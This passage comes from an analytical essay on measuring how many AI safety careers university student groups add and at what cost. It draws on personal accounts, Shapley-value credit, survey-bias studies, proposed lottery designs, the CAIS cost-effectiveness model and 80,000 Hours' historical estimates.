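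More importantly, the organisers were trying to predict *whether* someone would get involved. Supporters of elite universities mostly argue that students there will do more good *if* they get involved, because they are more able or will have more influence. A commenter on the Yale study proposed scoring applicants on how much good they would do if they got involved. McCurdy and Woodside were interested but doubted they would be good at predicting this, and it would take many years to find out whether they were.

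### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing universities as they stand will always mix up the group, the students and the city. A better approach is to look at how each university changes when a group starts. Suppose four graduates of University A entered the field in the five years before its group began, and ten in the five years after. At a similar university, B, which never had a group, the numbers were three and six because the whole field was growing. The estimated effect of A's group is

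(10 − 4) − (6 − 3) = 3 careers.

Simply counting A's graduates would credit the group with up to ten. Subtracting B's figures removes the growth that would have happened anyway, and comparing each university with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences in students and neighbours.

Counts this small vary a lot by chance. If entrants arrive roughly independently, the estimate of three has a standard error of about √(10 + 4 + 6 + 3) ≈ 4.8, so one pair of universities would be too few to detect an effect of that size. With 50 pairs, the standard error of the average falls to about 0.7, and an effect of three would be easy to detect. Answering the question about selectivity would require enough pairs of selective universities, and enough pairs of non-selective ones, to compare the two averages.

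Eighty-one universities took part in a two-week starter programme that CEA ran for new groups, and 56 of them went on to its longer accelerator. The other 25 are an imperfect comparison, since CEA presumably preferred groups with stronger organisers, but they had at least shown an interest in starting a group. Stanford's group stopped and started while the university stayed just as selective, so its active and inactive years can also be compared.

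It is harder to find the entrants without asking people who already know them. A researcher could look up where and when everyone on the staff lists of AI safety organisations had studied. This would include people whom no adviser had ever met. The researcher could then use each group's membership and organiser-hours to calculate careers per member and per hour.

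## What members would have done without the group

Nobody has yet published a good comparison between universities, so the most direct evidence on what groups change comes from former members' guesses about what they would have done otherwise. Asya Bergal published nine personal accounts in 2026, alongside the survey in which a quarter of respondents named a university group. She approached people who, within the past five years, had started work she thinks is high-impact, and asked how they had come to it and which influences had been most important or most counterfactual.

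Bergal's accounts show how many different things people can mean when they call a group counterfactual. Bergal hand-picked them, so they aren't evidence of how often groups matter.

### Nine accounts

Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, comes close to saying that he owes his career to Harvard's AI safety group. He had long thought that superintelligent AI would be frightening, but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the group's reading course and made most of his close friends there. He calls the group "probably fairly counterfactual", and imagines that without it he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". It is unclear from this what job he would have had, or whether he would have found the field later or never.

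Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, credits students in the same group with noticing him and repeatedly pushing him to apply for things. He calls this "pretty counterfactual" because it made him much more likely to attend a research bootcamp, which led to an internship. But Harvard had no formal AI safety club when Wu arrived. Seven to ten people met every week in a dining hall to talk about risks to human survival, and they might have kept meeting even if nobody had founded a club. Losing only the club's name and budget could have affected Wu's career quite differently from losing those people.

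Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming, but didn't know anyone was working on making it safe. He calls getting connected with Harvard's AI safety community "really counterfactual".

Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient Giving, had found 80,000 Hours before university and then argued about AI with friends from Oxford's effective altruism group. Brewer guesses that without such people around, it would have taken about six months longer to start taking AI safety seriously. Someone from the group also suggested applying for the ERA fellowship, so the group's effect may go beyond those six months.

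Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the only one of the nine who names another career. He expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time job at Jane Street, a trading firm. He lists the Cambridge effective altruism group as one of several influences, along with online writing he read at 14, a summer programme, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. The group gave him friends and a sense that he should perhaps do something about these ideas in his career. He doesn't say whether he would have become a trader without it.

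Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, ranks the University of Queensland's effective altruism group as the most important of his influences. It introduced him to AI safety, and helping to run it taught him to manage projects. His ranking doesn't necessarily show how much he would have missed without the group, because he had been reading LessWrong since high school and might have come across AI safety there anyway.

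Groups have a smaller or less direct role in the other three accounts. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, does not name a student group, although someone handed him a book about superintelligence in his first week at university. Rachel Weinberg started a group but leaves it off her list of what mattered most. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI, never had time for Stanford's group, so he would not appear on a membership list. But its leaders asked him to help with community-building at MIT, and he counts that request among his main influences.

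### Three influences and one career

Kaufman also credits things other than the group. He met Redwood's chief executive at a retreat for the Harvard and MIT groups, and thinks he probably would not have his current job without their conversation. He also says that an internship at Redwood was necessary. Giving the club, the chief executive and the internship each full credit for his career would count the same career three times.

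The same thing happens in a simpler, invented case. A student enters the field and credits a university group, a careers adviser and a training programme. An evaluator could divide the credit by any of three rules:

- **Full counterfactual credit.** Each influence gets its whole counterfactual impact, whatever the others get. William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, in a passage quoted in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, recommends this measure.
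- **Equal shares.** Each of the three gets a third.
- **Shapley values.** The evaluator imagines the influences arriving one at a time, notes what each adds when it arrives, and averages this over every possible order. The method comes from game theory, and Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that effective altruists should use it in place of counterfactual credit.

Suppose that the student needed the group and at least one of the other two. Three influences can arrive in six orders, and the career happens as soon as the group and one other are present:

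| Order of arrival | Influence that completes the career |
|---|---|
| Group, adviser, programme | Adviser |
| Group, programme, adviser | Programme |
| Adviser, group, programme | Group |
| Adviser, programme, group | Group |
| Programme, group, adviser | Group |
| Programme, adviser, group | Group |

The group completes the career in four orders out of six, so its Shapley value is 2/3. The adviser and the programme get 1/6 each. Other assumptions about what the student needed give other results:

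| What the student needed | Full counterfactual credit (group, adviser, programme) | Total | Equal shares | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| The group and either of the others | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/3 each | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Any one of the three | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

If every influence on a career gets full counterfactual credit, the total exceeds one career when at least two influences were each indispensable, and falls short of one when the influences could have replaced one another. Sempere illustrates the second problem with calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently. Each would have invented it without the other, so this rule gives neither man any credit.

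Real influences mostly change the odds. Suppose the student had a 10 per cent chance of entering the field with none of the three and a 70 per cent chance with all of them. Without the group the chance would have been 30 per cent, without the adviser 50, and without the programme 40. Full counterfactual credit is then

(70 − 30) + (70 − 50) + (70 − 40) = 90 percentage points,

although the three together added only 60. To find the Shapley values, the evaluator also needs to know the student's chances with each influence alone. If those were 25 per cent with the group, 15 with the adviser and 20 with the programme, the Shapley values are 27.5, 12.5 and 20 points, which do add up to 60.

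This calculation required eight probabilities for one student, while giving the group full credit required only two. Shapley values ensure that the shares of credit add up correctly, but they require more guesses about what people would have done in other circumstances.

### Which rule a funder should use

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that each contributor can deserve full credit for a shared outcome. It describes a donor who hears of effective altruism through one organisation and picks charities with the help of a second. If the donation depended on all three, each of them made the whole difference. Adding the three figures together is a mistake, because what would have happened without one of them is a different question from what would have happened without all three, and the answers need not match.

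Sempere replies that counting full credit can give people an incentive to choose worse projects. In an example he borrows, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. If each takes full credit for the joint project, each compares 15 units with 10 and chooses it, so the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Shapley values split the credit equally here, so each compares 7.5 with 10 and funds a separate project. When a commenter raised a version of this example, the essay's author replied that Alice could do even better by counterfactual standards if she persuaded Bob to coordinate. The commenter agreed in principle but doubted that organisations calculate their impact that way.

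Sharing credit can also lead people to make bad decisions. The essay's author imagines a project that many people have already contributed to, but that will fail unless one more person makes a small effort. The whole benefit depends on that person, who might decline to help if they counted only a tiny share of it. Commenters replied that a proper calculation would subtract what everyone else could have done with their time. The author also objected that dividing the benefits of an election among millions of voters makes voting look pointless even when a single vote might decide it. This objection is weaker because its calculation discounts the benefits twice, once for the number of voters and again for the small chance of casting the deciding vote.

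The more awkward problem for student groups is that a Shapley value depends on who is on the list. In the case where all three influences were necessary, the group gets a third. Add the student, whose own effort was surely necessary too, and it gets a quarter. Add the group's funder and it gets a fifth, although the group has done nothing differently. Sempere found the same effect in an invented vaccination campaign. When he split the government into ten agencies, the credit of a small charity that sent out reminders fell from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000. (The charity still looked more cost-effective than the agencies either way.)

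Full counterfactual credit is the right measure for a funder deciding whether to support one group when the advisers and training programmes will continue regardless, but not when the same funder pays for all of them. Bergal's team has funded university groups, 80,000 Hours and MATS, so it has to compare a world with all three to a world with none. In that comparison, the three careers in the first row of the table count as a single career supported by three grants.

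### People who would have come later

How much six months matters depends on when the important decisions about AI are made. If Brewer works in the field for 30 years, six months is about 2 per cent of that career, but if those decisions will all come within five years of Brewer's start, it is 10 per cent of the time that matters.

A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of those who begin serious work on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. If AI progresses that quickly, a group that brings someone into the field a year sooner could save most of a research career. Another commenter disagreed, arguing in part that very little of AI safety workers' impact comes through their research.

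A delay in becoming interested in AI safety can also become permanent for more ordinary reasons. Students choose jobs when they graduate, and someone who becomes interested a year after joining a trading firm would have to give up that salary to switch. Nanda nearly took a trading job in 2020. For someone in his position, a group could have changed his career just by getting him interested sooner.

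Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, thinks he would probably have reached AI governance eventually, but says that a career development grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. He doesn't say how much sooner, and most people would find that hard to estimate.

### Places that someone else would have filled

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and a cohort has about 120 places. A member who gets a place because of a university group's coaching is therefore likely to displace another applicant.

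Sempere considers an extreme case in which three equally good applicants with nothing else to do compete for one job worth 100 units. The organisation's counterfactual impact is 100, and each applicant's is zero because either of the others would have done just as well. The Shapley values are 75 for the organisation and 8.3 for each applicant. By either measure, a group that supplied the successful applicant has achieved very little.

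Applicants differ in ability, and a runner-up who loses a place to a group member may take one on another programme, displacing a third person, who then looks elsewhere. The chain stops when someone leaves the field or takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. The group adds a person to the field if employers have posts they can't fill, but if the number of places is fixed, every chain ends with someone leaving and the group only improves the mix of people.

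How much displacement reduces a group's impact therefore depends on what its members go on to do. Many people compete for places in research programmes for beginners. Bergal thinks that organisations which recruit and train people are much shorter of talent, and that many recent hires at research and policy organisations would do more good by founding or joining one. She funds such organisations and wrote partly to recruit for them, but the number of applicants to MATS is consistent with at least the claim that beginners' programmes are crowded.

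Some people also create positions for others. Kidd has co-led MATS since late 2022, and Hobbhahn founded an organisation that employs people. One founder could make up for many members who only took positions that others would have filled, although founders may be replaceable too. MATS already existed when Kidd joined its organising team, and someone else might have expanded it.

### Careers given up and people put off

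A new AI safety researcher is also someone who didn't become something else. The gain to the world is

value of the person's work in the field − value of the work they would otherwise have done.

Organisers usually assign zero value to what a member would have done otherwise. That may be nearly right for a student who would have drifted into consulting, but less so for one who was heading for medicine. A commenter on Bergal's post asked why somebody with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless, or a background in public health, should switch to AI, and reported meeting dozens of people who seemed to feel pressed to do so. Another commenter replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were doing exceptional work on AI risk. Undergraduates have less experience to give up, but they also have less to base the decision on.

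*University EA Groups Need Fixing* argues that students who settle on AI safety have probably not compared it rigorously with other causes, and have often deferred to organisations such as 80,000 Hours without admitting it. The essay doesn't present this as a disaster, since such comparisons are very hard. But if it is right, some members would have done more good in work that suited them better, even though every count of career changes includes them as successes.

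People also disagree about which careers to count. Wu works on safety at OpenAI, and Nanda does so at Google DeepMind. One commenter on Bergal's post hoped that recent recruitment would not produce many new employees for AI companies. Someone with that view would subtract some of the careers organisers are proudest of.

A group can also drive students away. In an appendix, Bergal accepts that programmes like those she funds can alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, misrepresent important ideas, or empower people who go on to do damage. She lists Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and prominent effective altruist donor later convicted of fraud, among the substantial negatives. Her best guess is that the good has clearly outweighed the harm, but she presents this as an overall impression, not a calculation.

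A rough calculation shows where the danger lies. Suppose that 400 students come to a group's events in a year and 380 of them never return. If each of those 380 had a 0.5 per cent chance of entering the field anyway, the group can't lose more than

380 × 0.005 = 1.9 careers,

even if it put every one of them off for life. A group can't do much damage among people who were very unlikely to enter the field in the first place. But suppose that ten of the 380 had already read widely about AI risk and had a 40 per cent chance each. If a pushy first meeting halves that chance, the group loses two careers from those ten people alone. A student who likes to pick holes in arguments, and who gets thanks instead of answers, may be exactly the kind of researcher the field wants.

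Surveys of people in the field miss students whom a group put off the field for good, but researchers could at least ask respondents whether a group had ever put them off for a time. That would identify those who later entered the field by another route.

### How far to trust the answers

All of this relies on people's ability to judge what a programme did for them. Economists have tested that ability with programmes that admitted people by lottery, where the outcomes of applicants who lost show how the winners would have done, on average, without the programme.

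Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, examined three American programmes for people seeking work. They estimated how much different kinds of participant had benefited from each programme and checked whether those who had benefited more also gave it more credit. They found essentially no relationship in two programmes and a modest one in the third, mainly among older participants. They suspect the third result differed because participants were asked a better-worded question.

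*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, an earlier paper by the same economists, looked at one of the programmes where the relationship was absent. Participants' assessments still varied with how much service they had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since they started. People seem to credit the programme when they see that their lives are going well.

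The survey question in that case was whether the training had "helped you get a job or perform better on the job". In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy similarly asked whether each influence had helped or hindered. Nearly all the respondents were doing well, and many had spent years in their groups. If they judged as the job seekers did, they would have rated the groups highly whether or not the groups had changed anything.

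*A Firm of One's Own* (Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in Nairobi that tested people's guesses about what they would have done without a programme. The researchers offered women aged 18 and 19 either a cash grant or a package of training, equipment and advice for starting a small business. The package raised the share who were self-employed by 11.9 percentage points. The researchers then asked participants how likely they would have been to run a business without the programme. The women's guesses were so high that, taken at face value, they implied that the programme had *reduced* self-employment.

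Former members may underestimate a group's influence on them for two reasons. People who have learned to do something forget that they once couldn't, and people tend to credit themselves for their success. Both apply to a researcher looking back on a student club. The arguments about AI now seem obvious to her, so she assumes she would have accepted them anyway.

This bias would make people give groups too little credit, whereas gratitude, good fortune and being asked by a funder would make them give too much. Nobody knows which is stronger among AI safety researchers, so it would be a mistake to correct their accounts in only one direction and call the result cautious. Kaufman's "fairly counterfactual" and Brewer's six months are honest guesses that could be much too high or much too low.

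The Nairobi researchers got much more accurate answers with another question. They asked each woman to imagine 100 women like herself who had applied and not got in, and to estimate how many were now running a business. Then they asked the same about 100 who had got in. The average difference between the two answers was 12.3 points, and the true difference was 11.9. For the cash grant, the average difference was 10.6 points and the true difference was 12.9. Participants overestimated how common self-employment was in both groups, but subtracting one answer from the other removed most of the error.

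Any group or funder could ask former members the same two questions, but none seems to have published such a survey. The answers would probably be less accurate than in Nairobi. Participants there could see what other young women in their neighbourhood were doing, whereas few students know what happened to the people who didn't get into their reading course.

### Designs that would do better

Looking up similar people who did not join a group would be more reliable than asking members to imagine what they would have done without it. Researchers have done this in other fields. In *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019) studied 3,075 medical graduates who had applied to a research training programme at the US National Institutes of Health between 1965 and 1975. They compared the careers of those who attended with those of applicants with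 similar records who passed the first round of selection but were not admitted. Their question, whether a short, intense exposure to research can redirect a career, is close to the one about student groups. They could study it decades later because the programme's applicants were still identifiable.

People Lab, a research group at Harvard, compared fellows in public-sector programmes with finalists who had not taken part. The finalists were more likely to go on to work in universities, consulting, law, software or banking, and the lab concluded that fellowships can help government recruit and keep people. But some of these finalists may have turned a place down, perhaps because they already preferred to work in banking.

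University groups could use this near-miss design now. Organisers' selection of applicants would bias the comparison, but perhaps not by much. At Yale, the effective altruism group's interview scores hardly predicted which admitted applicants would become involved. If organisers' judgement is as poor near the cut-off, applicants just above and just below it should be fairly similar.

A lottery would remove the remaining doubt, if enough people took part. Suppose that 5 per cent of those turned away enter the field, and that a place on the course raises this to 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, an evaluator needs in each half of the lottery about

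7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430 people.

No single group is large enough to run such a trial in a year. Georgia Tech had about 150 applicants for 58 places on its technical course in autumn 2025. It could have given 30 places to the people it most wanted and drawn lots among the next 56 applicants for the other 28. About 16 groups of that size would have to do the same to fill 430 places by lot. *University/city groups*, which discusses possible trials with effective altruism groups, describes the groups as highly autonomous, with limited collaboration between them. A funder that pays for many groups is in the best position to organise a joint trial.

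A lottery for places on the course would measure the value of a place, not the value of having a group on campus. People who lost could still come to talks, take an online course or apply again the following term. If losing discouraged them, the comparison would overstate the value of the course.

An organisation that sets up groups could estimate the effect of a whole group by founding them at different universities in a random order. Comparing a university before and after its group began can mislead, because groups tend to start when several keen students arrive together, and those students might have entered the field regardless. By the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's count, 63 of the top 100 American universities have no AI safety group. The initiative could look for founders at 31 of them, chosen at random, this year and at the other 32 a few years later, then compare how many graduates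 of each set enter the field. The comparison would have to include all 31 universities in the first set, even those where no founder turned up. The result would not settle the argument about Harvard and Stanford, which already have groups.

The quickest improvement would be to extend BlueDot Impact's study of its 2022 online course. BlueDot looked up everyone it had accepted, but that could not show how many of the 85 new entrants who had already wanted to work on AI safety needed the course. It had accepted 342 people from 450 applications, so about 108 were unsuccessful. If BlueDot still has the unsuccessful applicants' forms, it could look them up in the same way and compare accepted and rejected people who started with the same intentions. Groups of this size would be large enough to detect a gap of about ten percentage points.

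## What a career change costs

The price of a career change is a group's cost divided by the number of careers it added. No group knows how many careers it added, so every published price relies on an assumption about that number. The most detailed estimate comes from a model that researchers built for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that also runs courses for newcomers to the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the model to a "top-tier" student group and estimates a cost of about $7,000 for each year of standardised research.

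### How the CAIS model works

The standardised year is the *quality-adjusted research year*, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done today, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning who is at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how well AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Work that departs from this standard counts for more or less than one. For each participant,

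QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

where t is years from now. Scientist-equivalence converts other jobs into research scientists. The modellers count a professor as 10 scientists, and an engineer or a doctoral student as 0.1. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

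The modellers start with a deliberately crude example. A student graduates in two years and has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, in which case they work on adversarial robustness until year 60. Without the programme, the student would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. The programme therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student.

They then apply the model to a hypothetical group, a blend of the AI safety groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, with a yearly budget of $350,000. About $68,000 of that is fixed and the rest grows with the number of students. They replace the crude assumptions one set at a time:

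| Assumptions added | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and number of students | 180 | 520 |
| Chances of getting research jobs | 170 | 470 |
| Ability and relevance | 980 | 2,800 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, time discount | 50 | 140 |

The first row implies about 180 ÷ 1.16 = 155 students. These are only the students new to the group that year, roughly a third of everyone the modellers expected it to reach. Georgia Tech's group accepted 169 people onto its courses in 2025–26, so 155 is realistic for a large group.

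In the last row, $350,000 ÷ 50 gives the $7,000. The modellers put three other student programmes through the same steps. Dividing their first-stage results by 1.16 shows how many participants each had:

| Programme | Budget | Participants | Cost per participant | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 24 | $2,100 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 155 | $2,300 | 50 | 140 |
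| Machine-learning safety course | $330,000 | 55 | $6,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 112 | $80,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme for selected high-school students, with scholarships. It produced slightly more research per participant than the student group, but comes last because each participant cost 35 times as much. The stipends go to undergraduates who already have a research opportunity in the field. A student group may well have first interested those undergraduates in the field, so a funder who moved all the money from groups to stipends might run short of people to pay.

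### Data and guesses

The budgets and participant numbers reflect programmes that had recently run. Most of the other inputs came from a survey of practitioners and from CAIS staff. The modellers call the assumptions "first-pass guesses" and say that other people supplied most of them after "a short moment of thought". The modellers then adjusted them for consistency.

The two largest steps in the student group's result are among the least well supported. Adjusting for ability and relevance multiplies the result by 5.8. In the model, undergraduates in the group have average ability and doctoral students have 1.5 times the average, so most of that increase comes from relevance, which is CAIS's opinion of which research matters. The last step divides the result by about 20, largely because the modellers treat research a year from now as worth 20 per cent less than research today.

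The "counterfactual" results also depend on what members would have done without a group, which the modellers assumed rather than measured. They assumed that, without either programme, the group's members and the students on CAIS's course would have done equally relevant research. Georgia Tech's organisers say that almost all their successful members had expressed interest in AI safety early on. If that is typical, members would have done more relevant research anyway than the model assumes, and the estimate of 50 QARYs is too high.

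The modellers tested some of this by changing labour hours by a factor of about 1.8, other fixed costs by a factor of 3.2, and the chances of getting a research job by a third. Most results barely changed. One test, which widened or narrowed the gap in value between scientists and other research workers, changed the student group's result by a factor of three or more, probably because the group includes doctoral students whose current work counts for a tenth of a scientist's.

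A one-third change in job prospects is small, though, compared with the uncertainty about how much of Georgia Tech's intake reached the field, which could be 4 or 15 per cent depending on who is counted. The modellers also concede that a programme's estimated final impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which research is relevant.

Readers of the model mostly questioned its assumptions about ability and relevance. One asked how the modellers got the ability figures, and wanted the inputs based on evidence separated from those that were CAIS's own views. Another could not see how paying one scientist for one year, a baseline in the model, could yield 84 QARYs. One of the modellers explained that the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on trojans (hidden faults that someone has planted in an AI system), a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial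 robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84.

This reply matters for the student group because the modellers describe the group as competitive with funding researchers directly, at 140 QARYs per $1 million against 170 for the scientist. But the baseline of 170 assumes that a funder can reliably pick a scientist ten times better than average. With an average scientist, the baseline would fall to 17 and the group would look about eight times as cost-effective as direct funding. Another reader found every ability variable in the code set to one and asked where the factor of ten came from.

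### From research years to careers

A price of $7,000 per QARY is easily mistaken for a price per career. At a discount of 20 per cent a year, an average scientist who starts today and never leaves produces

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 QARYs

on adversarial robustness, however long the career. If that person starts in five years, the figure is 5 × 0.8⁵ = 1.6. More relevant research raises it in proportion, so the group's 50 QARYs could represent many careers or very few:

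| Relevance of the research | QARYs per career | Careers in 50 QARYs | Cost per career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adversarial robustness) | 1.6 | about 30 | $11,000 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 6 | $57,000 |
| 10 (trojans) | 16 | 3 | $115,000 |

This simplifies the model by leaving out the years people take to reach full productivity and the chance that they quit. Including those would raise the number of careers and lower the cost of each. But 30 extra careers from 155 new students is hard to believe, because Georgia Tech counted 15 placements in an outlier year, and that count included some short fellowships and didn't exclude people who would have entered the field anyway. Three to six is more credible. The middle row is also closest to the average relevance that the modellers gave the group's research. On that reading, an additional career costs roughly $50,000 to $120,000 in the model.

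### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which small teams work on a research project for a few weeks under a mentor. It is not a student group, but unlike any student group, it has an outside estimate of how many participants it turned into researchers. The organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 for the estimate. Holton and Yagudin disclose that both of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, although the directors and the organisers could comment before publication.

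Holton's team surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies out of 249. It also looked up 101 people from three camps that had run online, whether or not they had answered. The two sources gave four conversion rates:

- 21 of the 101 (20.8 per cent) had published something on AI or AI safety after the camp, apart from their camp project, and nothing before it.
- 8 of the 101 (7.9 per cent) remained after the team removed people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields.
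- 4 of the 24 survey respondents (16.7 per cent) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research.
- 4 of 249 (1.6 per cent) is the rate if nobody who ignored the survey was converted.

Holton preferred the 7.9 per cent and settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent, in which he had 70 per cent confidence. With 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000,

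lowest cost = $60,000 ÷ (10% × 100) = $6,000 per new researcher

highest cost = $300,000 ÷ (5% × 100) = $60,000 per new researcher

The 1.6 per cent rate would give a cost of about $37,000 to $187,000. That rate is almost certainly too low, because it counts silence as failure. The 7.9 per cent rate may be too high. It rests on eight people whose publication records changed after the camp, and some of them might have published without it, since participants had already sought out an AI safety programme. Holton had expected to find hardly any real changes of direction and was surprised by how many there were.

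Holton and Yagudin compared the cost of a new researcher, for which they used a figure of about $40,000, with the roughly $80,000 it takes to support an existing researcher for a year on a nonprofit grant. MATS replied that this was a false equivalence, since a new researcher who can't get funding does no research. It said the field is short of mentors and training more than money. MATS also said that much of its impact comes from speeding up people who might have entered the field anyway, so a price per conversion would leave out most of what it does.

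According to the reply, MATS thinks it is generally much cheaper to turn "unknown talent" into "informed talent" than to turn informed people into researchers who can win funding or a job. Student groups mostly do the first, cheaper part. One commenter had started with the camp, taken an AI safety course alongside it, attended MATS twice and was living on a research grant. Training that researcher cost the total of all those programmes, so a group that reports only its own spending per career leaves out the later, more expensive stages. An organiser of the camp objected to the idea of stages, because people's paths are rarely so orderly and some return to the camp as experts. Such paths make it even harder to work out which programme's costs belong to which career.

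### Prices from the 2010s

For several years, 80,000 Hours published its cost per changed career plan. The figures come from a small charity in a young movement, so they are not a guide to current prices, but they show how much the cost per change depends on what is counted.

80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) put the cost at £3,500 per "significant plan change". More than half of that was money the staff could have donated if they had taken well-paid jobs elsewhere. A change counted as significant if someone said the organisation had shifted their likelihood of pursuing a path by at least 20 percentage points. A student whose chance of going to medical school rose from 55 to 75 per cent would qualify without changing career. The staff thought they were more likely to have overstated their influence than understated it, partly because about a quarter of the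 107 people knew them personally.

Two years later, 80,000 Hours (2016) put the cost of a change at £470, plus about one person-week of work. Efficiency may well have improved, but the organisation had also changed its unit to "impact-adjusted" changes, scoring a large change as 10 and a minor one as 0.1.

80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) estimated the cost of large changes separately. The organisation spent $65,000 in September 2017 and expected that month's work to lead to eight changes rated 10 within 18 months, or $8,100 each. Including what the staff could have achieved in other jobs raised the cost to $42,000 each. Only about 40 per cent of the people with such changes had already started having an impact, and many of the others were applying to or attending graduate school. At that rate, $8,100 per changed plan is about $20,000 per person who has started having an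 impact.

The fivefold jump from $8,100 to $42,000 came from a survey of effective altruist organisations, which said they would pay very large sums to keep good staff. On that basis, 80,000 Hours valued a year of an employee's time at $528,000, up from $86,000 the year before. It attributed at least some of the rise to the effective altruism community becoming much less short of money. A cost estimate that includes people's time can therefore change several-fold depending on someone's opinion of what else those people might have done.

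Effective altruism groups have produced even less evidence on costs. *Cost-effectiveness of The Introductory EA Program and 80,000 Hours' 1-on-1 program* estimates that the advising programme took about nine hours of work per quality-adjusted call in 2022 (0.109 calls per hour), and adds that estimates of costs and benefits for university groups would be useful too. A critical essay, *we need more discussion and clarity on how university groups*, argues that an organiser's value depends on how many people became highly engaged who would not have otherwise. Without that number, a group can only calculate its spending per engaged member, including those who would have become engaged anyway.

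### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical group at a selective university spends $200,000 a year and uses 2,500 hours of volunteer time, about what eight students would work at ten hours a week during term. MATS has paid its fellows $30 to $50 an hour, so $40 an hour is a reasonable value for the time of students who could be doing research. At that rate, the volunteers' time is worth $100,000, and the group's full cost is $300,000 a year.

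Each year some people enter the field and credit the group. Some would never have entered without it. The rest would have come later, and the group gains only the years between. Assuming that a career in the field lasts 20 years,

equivalent careers = people who credit the group × [share who would not have entered + share who would × (years gained ÷ 20)]

In the middle case, five people credit the group, 30 per cent of them would not have entered, and the others each gain a year:

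5 × [0.30 + 0.70 × (1 ÷ 20)] = 1.7 careers

| | Low impact | Middle | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who credit the group | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Share who would not have entered | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Years gained by each of the others | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Equivalent careers | 0.37 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| Cost per career, budget only | $540,000 | $120,000 | $36,000 |
| Cost per career with volunteers' time | $820,000 | $180,000 | $55,000 |

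The inputs are guesses, but they have some basis. Ten is below Georgia Tech's best year, and three is below British Columbia's first. The share of a third comes from AI Safety Camp's survey, in which twelve of 24 respondents gave the camp some credit for their move into the field. Four called it pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. BlueDot's equivalent share was lower, at 20 of 105, or 19 per cent. A tenth would mean that groups mostly attract people who would enter the field anyway, and a half would mean that students are much easier to redirect than adults who apply to a research camp.

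The cost per career depends most on the share. With everything else at the middle values and the volunteers' time included, the cost is $410,000 if the share is 10 per cent and $110,000 if it is 50 per cent. The years gained hardly matter as long as careers last 20 years. In the middle case, speed-ups make up only a tenth of the total.

Forty dollars an hour may also be the wrong value for volunteers' time. 80,000 Hours estimated that its own staff cost about $300 an hour, including the value of what else they could have done. At that rate, the middle case rises to about $570,000 per career. That rate is surely too high for a first-year student who books rooms, but it may be about right for the few organisers who could already be doing good research. Running a group also trains the organisers, which offsets some of the cost of their time, and they may themselves be among the five who credit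 the group.

Small clubs aren't necessarily cheaper per career. The median effective altruism group in 2020 ran on about 20 organiser-hours a month. Suppose such a club spends $10,000 a year, for a full cost of about $20,000. With the middle case's share and speed-up, it would match the larger group's $180,000 per career if it produced one person every three years who credits it. Because the numbers are so small, a club could be excellent value and still have nothing to report to a funder for two years in a row.

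### What a career is worth

Whether $180,000 is a lot depends on the value of the career. For the 2020 survey, Open Phil asked advisers to recommend people they would give up a $150,000 donation to keep in the field, which allows a rough comparison.

In the middle case, each career costs $120,000 if volunteers' time is left out and more than $150,000 if it is counted. At $150,000 per career, a group that costs $300,000 a year must add the equivalent of two careers a year. Under the middle case's other assumptions, six people a year would have to credit the group.

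The guideline was a minimum for people advisers had already noticed, and Open Phil expected advisers to interpret it in quite different ways. Many respondents must have seemed worth more than $150,000, but most people who enter the field through a student group have not yet impressed anyone. If only half of a group's additional entrants would ever meet the standard, and the others added little, the middle case would cost $360,000 for each entrant who met it, and displacement would raise that figure further.

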